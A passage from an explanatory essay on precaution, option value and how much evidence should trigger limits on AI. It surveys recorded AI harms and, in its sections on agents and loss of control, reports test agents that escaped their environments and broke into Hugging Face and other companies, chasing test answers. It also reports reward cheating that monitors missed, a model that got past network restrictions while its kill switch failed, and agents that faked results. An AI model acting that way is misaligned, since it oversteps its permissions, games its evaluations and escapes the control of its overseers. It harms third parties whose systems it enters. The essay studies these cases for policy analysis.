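The trial is this attractive only if the harm is proportional to exposure. Putting a toxic dye in 1 per cent of toys might injure about 1 per cent as many children as putting it in all of them. A dangerous microbe that spreads by itself could do all its damage from one field. If a 1 per cent trial risks the full loss of 100, it is worth 0.09 − 10 + 9 = −0.91, which is worse than never using the technology.

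The trial also has to be good at detecting danger, because if it misses a danger, people will adopt the technology in the second period and suffer the full loss. With these numbers, the trial beats immediate adoption only if it would detect a dangerous technology more than nine times in ten. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions about option value need to change when people can develop a resource partially, as they do in a trial.

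### What irreversibility changes

The threshold formula gives the same answers for this example, as long as *C* and *L* describe the specific restriction. A permanent ban on a safe technology costs 20 and a ban on a dangerous one averts 100, so the threshold is 20/120, or 17 per cent. The chance of danger is 10 per cent, which is below the threshold, so a permanent ban is unjustified. A one-period pause in which scientists learn whether the technology is dangerous costs 10 and still averts 100. Its threshold is 10/110, or 9 per cent, so the pause is justified.

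Suppose instead that the harm were reversible. A dangerous technology would cause a loss of 50 in each period, and people could withdraw it after the first. A pause would then prevent a loss of only 50, so the threshold for pausing would be 10/60, or 17 per cent, and people should adopt the technology immediately. In both versions, a dangerous technology would do 100 units of damage if nobody stopped it, but a pause is worth more when people can't stop the damage after it starts.

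The risk of irreversible harm lowers the amount of evidence needed for a temporary restriction, if people will learn something during it. It gives much less support to a pause in which nobody investigates. Stewart takes a similar view in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*. He rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle and denies that uncertainty alone justifies precaution. But he wants regulators who are deciding whether to allow a risky activity to consider what they could learn first, and how strongly people dislike the risk of a large harm.

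Expecting to learn more can also be a reason to put off precautions. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, imagined two economies that consume a possibly toxic substance which builds up over time. The risk is the same in both, but people in only one of them expect scientists to learn more about it. Those people have a reason to delay sacrifices until they know which ones are necessary. They also have a reason to cut back now, because they will probably consume more later if the news is good, which would expose them to more risk.

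Gollier and his colleagues found that expecting better science justifies cutting back earlier only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence means how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain. On a common scale of risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk, the condition holds only for values below 1, and economists often use values of 1 or more. So when harm builds up gradually, the prospect of better science doesn't automatically favour early action, though the current evidence might still justify it.

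### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have used the same ideas to ask how quickly people should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it could not then switch back.

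In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage in each industry is one to five times its output, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't abandon it. The chance that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one, by the same reasoning as for an empty record of harm. It is about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous industries first and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

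Acemoglu and Lensman's surprising conclusion that people should adopt a better technology more slowly rests partly on their assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years forgoes relatively little of them. The conclusion holds only when the damage in an industry would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

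Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use, or temporarily keep it out of the industries where it is most dangerous while letting others use it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a two-period model. He assumes that people discover harm by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If they can withdraw AI when it proves harmful, this chance to learn is a reason to adopt it faster.

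Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a period but does damage of 50 a period if it is harmful, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it is. The expected value of using it for one period is 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −2.5. But using it everywhere shows whether it is harmful, and there is a 75 per cent chance that people can then carry on safely and gain another 10. That adds 7.5, so the whole plan is worth 5. In this example, AI is worth trying even though it is expected to do more harm than good in the first period.

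The two models differ in whether they assume people can learn about harm without using the technology widely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes known over time, however few industries have adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". The table gives his results for how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on the current estimates, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

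| | Harm shows up only in use | Harm shows up without use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Optimists slow down, pessimists may try some | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

Irreversibility makes optimists slow down in both columns, so the models agree more than their headline conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman think their assumption is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but add that if early adoption helps people learn, it may be worth experimenting in a few industries. Gans has moved in the same direction. His newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommended small-scale experiments rather than a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

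Some harms from AI can probably be assessed before it is in use, while others can't. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are very hard to assess beforehand. A school can't find out in a laboratory how a whole generation will study once every pupil has a chatbot, but researchers can test there whether a drug-design program will suggest poisons. The case for delay is therefore stronger for some AI harms than for others, and a single speed of adoption would be wrong for many uses of AI.

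*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, where people learn from the scaling up of a technology and from the passage of time. A company chooses how far to scale up the technology and can't scale it back down. The company is too willing to take risks, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator does.

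Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best protection in the worst case. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A company that goes slower than the cap has probably learnt something worrying or wants to wait for news. The regulator has no reason to interfere, because if even a company that likes risk would rather hold back, society should want it to.

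The proof doesn't determine where to set the cap for a real technology, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight, they think the letter was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. But the outcome doesn't establish whether a pause was sensible in 2023, just as the bacteria turning out to be harmless doesn't establish that Berg was wrong to ask for one in 1974.

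### Ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks calculations of this kind fail when the possible loss is total. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which he wrote with Rupert Read and three others, distinguishes local harms from ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the collapse of an ecosystem or human extinction. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis good enough for local harms, because people can recover and learn from them. Since nobody recovers from ruin, they consider a small chance of it unacceptable if people take that chance repeatedly.

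Suppose each new technology of some kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity. Each might look worth the risk by itself, but the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving a thousand is about 37 per cent. Taleb and his co-authors would therefore ban such technologies unless their makers can show that they are safe.

This is a good argument against judging each technology in isolation. A government that accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction needs to ask how many more such risks people will take. It is a weaker argument for refusing any risk of ruin, because the chance of surviving falls towards zero only if the risk stays high enough each time. If people learned enough from each technology to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about 1 in 500, however many they developed. People who refuse a technology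 also face repeated risks. Without rockets, for instance, nobody could deflect a large asteroid.

It is harder to decide which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and his co-authors counted genetically modified crops among them, because the crops' genes can spread and farmers plant the same varieties over huge areas. Many biologists were unconvinced, since most crops survive poorly outside farms. Mirror bacteria are a better example because they could spread from a single release. A small trial might be as dangerous as a full one, which rules out the usual method of starting small.

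### Very small probabilities

If *L* is large enough, almost any probability is above the threshold. When a disaster would be a billion times as bad as a needless ban, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is enough to justify the ban, and nobody can show that an imagined disaster is less likely than that. The rule would then justify banning any technology for which someone could describe a bad enough disaster, even with almost no evidence that it would happen.

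Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 paper by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

One reply is that tiny chances exist on both sides. Someone can imagine that a new battery will destroy the world, but someone else can imagine that a future inventor will need the battery to save it. Without evidence for either story, neither gives the government a reason to act. Another reply is that larger claims are usually less believable, so the chance that the mugger will pay should fall at least as quickly as his offer rises. This makes sense for the mugger, who can name any number he likes. It is less convincing for a virus,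 because one that could kill a hundred million people isn't necessarily a hundred times less likely than one that could kill a million.

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a cut-off, such as one in a million. But a company with ten thousand factories, each with a one-in-two-million chance of poisoning a city this year, could then ignore the danger from each factory, even though together they have about a 1 in 200 chance of doing so.

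In practice, a better protection is to require a plausible mechanism before anyone does the arithmetic, as Steel and Gardiner do and as the judges did when they rejected "mere conjecture" in the Pfizer case. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can disagree about what is plausible. But the objection has little force against someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 1 or 10 per cent, since people buy fire insurance against smaller risks.

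### Probabilities without past data

Acemoglu and Lensman based their 20 per cent chance of disaster on a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of existential risk they report as about 10 per cent. They doubled that figure to allow for lesser disasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would reject even the 10 per cent figure. Casper and colleagues quote them as writing that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every field, is "not meaningful", because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions".

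An insurer can price car cover because millions of drivers have crashed, but no AI has ever destroyed a civilisation, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate that risk. Their estimates differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months and barely changed their estimates. If the threshold for some restriction were 1 per cent, the decision would depend on which group's estimate the regulator used.

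But a government that refuses to estimate the probability of harm must still decide whether to restrict the technology. If it leaves the technology alone when *C* is 1 and *L* is 99, it acts as if the chance of harm were below 1 per cent. A commenter similarly replied to *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that keeping the status quo is also a decision. The commenter agreed that people should shrink very uncertain estimates but thought they should not discard them. The post calls for much stronger evidence before anyone takes drastic action on AI, yet supports cheap general preparations for unexpected crises, such as Finland's. The threshold formula also supports this distinction between drastic action and cheap preparation.

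People can also estimate some probabilities without a long record of disasters. NASA had lost only one space shuttle when Feynman reported the engineers' estimate that around 1 in 100 flights would end in disaster. By the end of the programme it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were roughly right and the managers were far off. The engineers did better because they knew how the parts had behaved in tests and on earlier flights. A probability that doesn't come from counting disasters can therefore be informative if the person who gives it can explain which observations it is based on. Many estimates of the risk of extinction from AI don't meet this condition, because they are little more than general impressions expressed as numbers.

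An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by writers sceptical of such estimates, recommends examining how a disaster could actually happen. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out human extinction through an AI-caused nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. The essay objects that such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, so extinction is the wrong standard for judging the safety of AI. This is right, and it makes estimation slightly easier, because a government deciding on a safeguard needs only the probability of any disaster bad enough to make the safeguard worthwhile, rather than the probability of extinction.

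It may not need a precise figure for that either. If reasonable estimates run from 2 to 20 per cent, they all justify a measure with a threshold of 1 per cent, and none justifies a measure with a threshold of 30 per cent. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommended policies that would be useful across a range of estimates, including very low ones. If the threshold is 10 per cent, some estimates justify the measure and others don't, so the government has to look for better evidence or a cheaper measure.

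### Restrictions that are hard to reverse

Restrictions can have irreversible costs too. When regulators delay a good drug, patients can die waiting for it, and those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a bad drug. The economist Charles Kolstad, whom Gollier and colleagues cite, pointed out that a company that buys pollution-control equipment can't immediately recover the money if the pollution proves harmless. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023, and their owners have been dismantling them, so a later government couldn't restart them just by repealing the phase-out law.

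Option value therefore counts against a restriction as well as for it. In the two-period example, a pause was worth 9 and immediate adoption 8, assuming the government would lift the pause if the technology proved safe. Let *q* be the chance that it never does, because officials lose interest or the engineers move on to other work. The pause is then worth 9(1 − *q*). If *q* is more than 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent, people would do better to adopt the technology immediately, despite the chance of an irreversible loss.

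An expiry date can reduce *q*, because the pause then ends unless somebody acts to extend it. But it can't eliminate *q*. California, for example, replaced its temporary ban on cloning with a permanent one. Someone who wants a pause on weak evidence therefore has to show both that it will end and what people will learn while it lasts.

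## What harm from capable AI is on record, and what would a record miss?

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale that Acemoglu and Lensman modelled, but it has caused smaller harms, and by late 2026 the public record of them was long. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They write that some of the risks have already caused documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

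### Fraud and intimate images

The best-documented harms come from people who use AI to deceive or humiliate others. Researchers at Cybernews sorted 346 cases from 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports that 132 of them were frauds, 107 of which used a deepfake, a fabricated voice, picture or video of a real person. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 to callers who imitated her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost about £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which fraudsters impersonated the firm's finance chief.

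These harms are documented, because the money is gone and the fake links the loss to AI, but the cases don't show how much AI added. Romance fraudsters were taking people's savings long before anyone could fake a film star's face, and some of these victims might have lost money anyway. A technology's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing tools, and a list of cases can't measure it. Researchers would have to find out, for instance, how often a call with a cloned voice succeeds when an ordinary fraudulent call would have failed.

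When someone makes sexual images of another person without consent, the image itself is the injury, so the harm is often easier to trace. In one recent entry in the database, police arrested a Florida man on suspicion of making and distributing such images of women, and officers say they found evidence on his devices. Congress addressed these images in the Take It Down Act of 2025. But Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-enabled fraud, blackmail and intimate images are remains limited, so the record shows that people are being hurt but gives no reliable estimate of how many.

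### Deaths at issue in chatbot lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* No court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death, and the settlement does not establish that it did, because companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs and publicity. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his distress instead of directing him to help. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denies that it contributed to his death.

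The deaths are on record, but nobody has conclusively traced them to a chatbot. They are therefore not yet documented harm in the strict sense, but they are not near misses either, because people died. The cause is hard to establish because people who are already in distress may turn to a chatbot for company. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would have been more than a million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. The chatbot may also have persuaded others to seek help, and no incident database records those cases.

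A court may still have better evidence in a case like this than about most products, since the saved conversations record exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, though they can't show what the boy would have done without the chatbot. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, much as they did with DES.

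### Agents that entered real systems

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, such as running programs and searching the web, without a person approving each one. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. Agents running those models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. Most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score it.

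Hugging Face's reported losses were small. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset.

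On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions by an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Independent testers found attempts on other organisations' systems, some of which had succeeded. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes that breach and the last two cases in the table.

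| Case | Reported loss | Documented harm or near miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Private data and credentials taken, systems rebuilt | Documented harm, and a near miss for something worse |
| Three companies, during Anthropic's tests | Login credentials stolen | Documented harm, apparently small |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | Access to non-public files | Documented breach, no injury reported |
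| ChatGPT users' images | 53 cases of users' images posted on image-hosting sites | Documented harm to privacy |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | None reported | Near miss |

AI agents have now caused documented harm, but losses this small would not justify a severe restriction on their own. The Hugging Face case matters more for what it could have led to. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of a service from which many programmers download software. If they had altered a popular file, the damage could have spread to people who had never heard of the test. No such damage occurred, so that part of the danger is conjecture.

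### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms", mostly from press reports. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The 2025 figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index. Cybernews gave 346 for the same year, perhaps because editors added cases between the two counts.

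They add some cases late. In September 2026 they entered a Kansas police officer's use of licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife, which a local television station had reported in October 2022. The same week they added a 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zurich, because prosecutors said the attacker had used ChatGPT in planning it. Another recent entry is about a transcription tool that put a false claim of drug use into a patient's medical record. Each of these cases adds one to the total, so the total is a very poor measure of severity. It also can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, since nobody counts the uses that go well. Most of the 2025 entries don't name a particular AI system.

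The OECD runs a larger monitor, which reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026. It draws on news stories and distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it might. But an entry can cover one event or hundreds. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering more than 300 reports of AI systems that escaped users' control, lied or ignored instructions. The monitor labelled the entry an incident, citing "multiple realized harms".

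Those reports came from the Loss of Control Observatory, a British-funded project that counted almost twice as many in July as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The observatory collects what users post on the social network X, so its count depends on who notices odd behaviour and posts about it. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports that most of the cases did no serious harm. In one, an Australian gym member's AI agent removed someone else from a waiting list to get its user into a morning session. It apologised but couldn't put the other person back.

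The companies hold far more records than the public does. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most are not known to have hurt anyone, and many are unpublished, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Companies run so many tests that large counts are easy to reach. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs designed to tempt it, so a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Comparing "tens of thousands" with the database's 362 would therefore be misleading, because the larger figure consists largely of misbehaviour without known harm, while the database counts events that reached the news.

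### Harm that builds up late

Some harm from AI could accumulate while everything appears to be working. A doctor who relies on a program to spot tumours gets less practice at spotting them herself. Her weaker skills matter only when the program fails or isn't available, and by then the hospital may have trained a generation of doctors the same way.

There is some evidence that doctors who rely on AI may become less skilled at working without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, and the software was a specialised image detector, not a chatbot. But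 if dependence on AI was the cause, a missed growth might become a cancer years later, and nobody would think to report it as an AI incident.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder to study. In an experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. Many people are known to rely on chatbots, but lasting damage to them, or to the skills of a whole profession, is still conjecture.

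Even a small effect can harm many people when a technology is widely used. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If regular use caused one extra case of serious depression a year for every 10,000 users (an invented rate), there would be 70,000 extra cases a year, on top of the hundreds of millions that already exist. An incident database would miss nearly all of the extra cases. Lost skills would be easier to detect, because hospitals could regularly test doctors without their software.

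### Harm nobody traces to AI

A scam email written by a chatbot looks to the victim like any other email. Much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies, as Bengio and colleagues note. These companies can search records of what their customers typed, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no such records. The known cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who used monitored services.

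Even a conspicuous attack can be difficult to attribute. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, because it had logged more than 17,000 events at a pace no human could match, but it said on 16 July that it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the agent was its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal.

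Investigators have observed attacks whose source stayed unknown for days or months. Nobody knows how many ordinary break-ins involve undetected AI, and cases involving developers' own agents are a poor basis for an estimate because those developers had logs to search.

Persuasion can leave even less trace. In 2024 and 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than a thousand comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. In some comments, the AI claimed an invented identity, such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them, which shows that such comments can pass unnoticed in at least one real forum. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content people write. Nobody has shown that a hidden AI campaign decided an election, but if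 one had, the result would not reveal it, because vote counts don't record what changed each voter's mind.

### Released weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. As observed with every popular open model, the developer can stop offering the weights but can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

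Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to submit. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Criminals can use open models the same way, and OpenAI predicts that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has documented a catastrophe caused by released weights. But if a published model turned out to have a dangerous ability, its developer could not withdraw the model as Merck withdrew Vioxx.

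### Biological weapons and the novices' trial

AI might let someone without training do laboratory work that used to require an expert, by explaining each step and working out why an experiment failed. A person who released a contagious virus could not take it back. No documented biological attack has depended on AI's help, so the evidence comes from tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study, a randomised trial run in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading chatbots of the time, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus harmless to people. Together, these tasks imitate much of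 the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent) and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. But chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

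This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Someone who gave such an effect a 50 per cent chance before the trial should still give it about 40 per cent after learning only that the trial found no significant difference. The slightly lower success rate in the AI group is a reason to go somewhat below that.

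Hong and colleagues' result doesn't transfer directly to a real attacker either. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up secretly, but an attacker might be more skilled, work for longer or use a newer model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. AI seems to help beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

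A small sample can make a new model look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tried to measure the marginal risk of releasing the company's model Beam by comparing the help novices got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The novices only wrote plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier and produced no statistically significant result. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", uplift being the extra help a model gives. But the lack of a significant result in such a small sample does not rule out a difference.

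### Safeguards added without a known harm

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed that anyone had been hurt, or even that its model could definitely give novices that much help.

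The developers' decisions are not evidence of harm, because "We could not rule it out" may mean that a test produced worrying results or only that it was too weak to settle the question. The decisions do suggest what developers consider practical. They kept the safeguards on unless tests showed them to be unnecessary, which is a limited version of the reversed burden, and still sold the products. One drawback is that the filters block some honest users' questions, as Hugging Face discovered with a different set of filters.

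### Loss of control

People would lose control of an AI system if they could no longer direct it or shut it down. This could happen if an agent gained access to outside computers and kept running there after its developer stopped the original. If people then couldn't find and remove every copy, the loss would be irreversible.

Parts of this story have happened. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI research model got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

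The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a five-level warning scale for loss of control over AI, described in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. OpenAI regained control each time, so permanent loss of control remains conjecture.

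### Engineering failures or warnings?

Sceptics attribute the 2026 incidents to ordinary carelessness. Experts told Axios (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026) that the causes were preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed their models' safeguards to see what the models could do. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in the Korea Times, adds that hacking with AI has involved faster or more sophisticated use of traditional methods, not new ones, and recommends "prudence more than panic". Breakthrough Journal's sceptics liken the incidents to test flights that push an aircraft until something fails. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in released products with reasonable safeguards, and worry more about what people will do with AI on purpose.

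This explains well why the agents could get out, but only partly why they tried. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating that its monitors missed, and that agents tried to probe their surroundings more often as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (whether a system pursues what its developers intend) as of security. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers who investigated the attack said that better security alone would not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

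The sceptics largely accept this account of the training but doubt that the same tendencies matter in products people use. The observatory's reports come from ordinary use, but most are minor and many are unverified. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a list of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Together, the reports and the list make it hard to regard the Hugging Face incident as a freak event, which is how some OpenAI staff reportedly see it, but they don't show that larger losses are coming.

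Feynman's objection to NASA applies to part of the sceptics' argument. The small losses at Hugging Face don't prove there was a safety margin, just as the uneroded part of an O-ring didn't, because nobody had designed the system to let agents out. OpenAI had also missed warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the comparison is limited, because a company can repair a test environment and try again much faster than NASA could fix an O-ring.

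That makes the disagreement partly testable. If the only problem is weak test environments, escapes should become rare once companies fix those environments. If training is also to blame, agents should keep trying to escape, and more capable ones should sometimes succeed. The September training run, two months after the Hugging Face attack, is some evidence that training is also to blame, but it is only one case. Better evidence would be how often each model tries to escape and how often it succeeds under similar conditions. Outsiders can't calculate those rates while so many incidents remain unpublished.

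## What standard of evidence should trigger limits on AI?

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI before anyone knows how often capable models misbehave. California's legislature faced this decision in 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody could then point to a disaster caused by an advanced model, so supporters and opponents of restrictions argued about how much evidence a legislature needs.

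### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and take reasonable steps to prevent one. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), the bill would also have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". It did not require them to get government permission to release a model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made this point in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), when they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

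Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener that August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" on the scale the bill addressed, whereas misinformation and discrimination were already a problem. She would apparently have accepted test results as evidence, not only documented injuries, because she also complained that nobody had developed standard tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm. She wanted rules against "demonstrable risks", which can include risks demonstrated by a good test.

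Lofgren asked for less evidence of the bill's drawbacks than of AI's risks. She warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models there, and her only example was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. Her forecast was reasonable given the limited evidence, as were some of the warnings she rejected.

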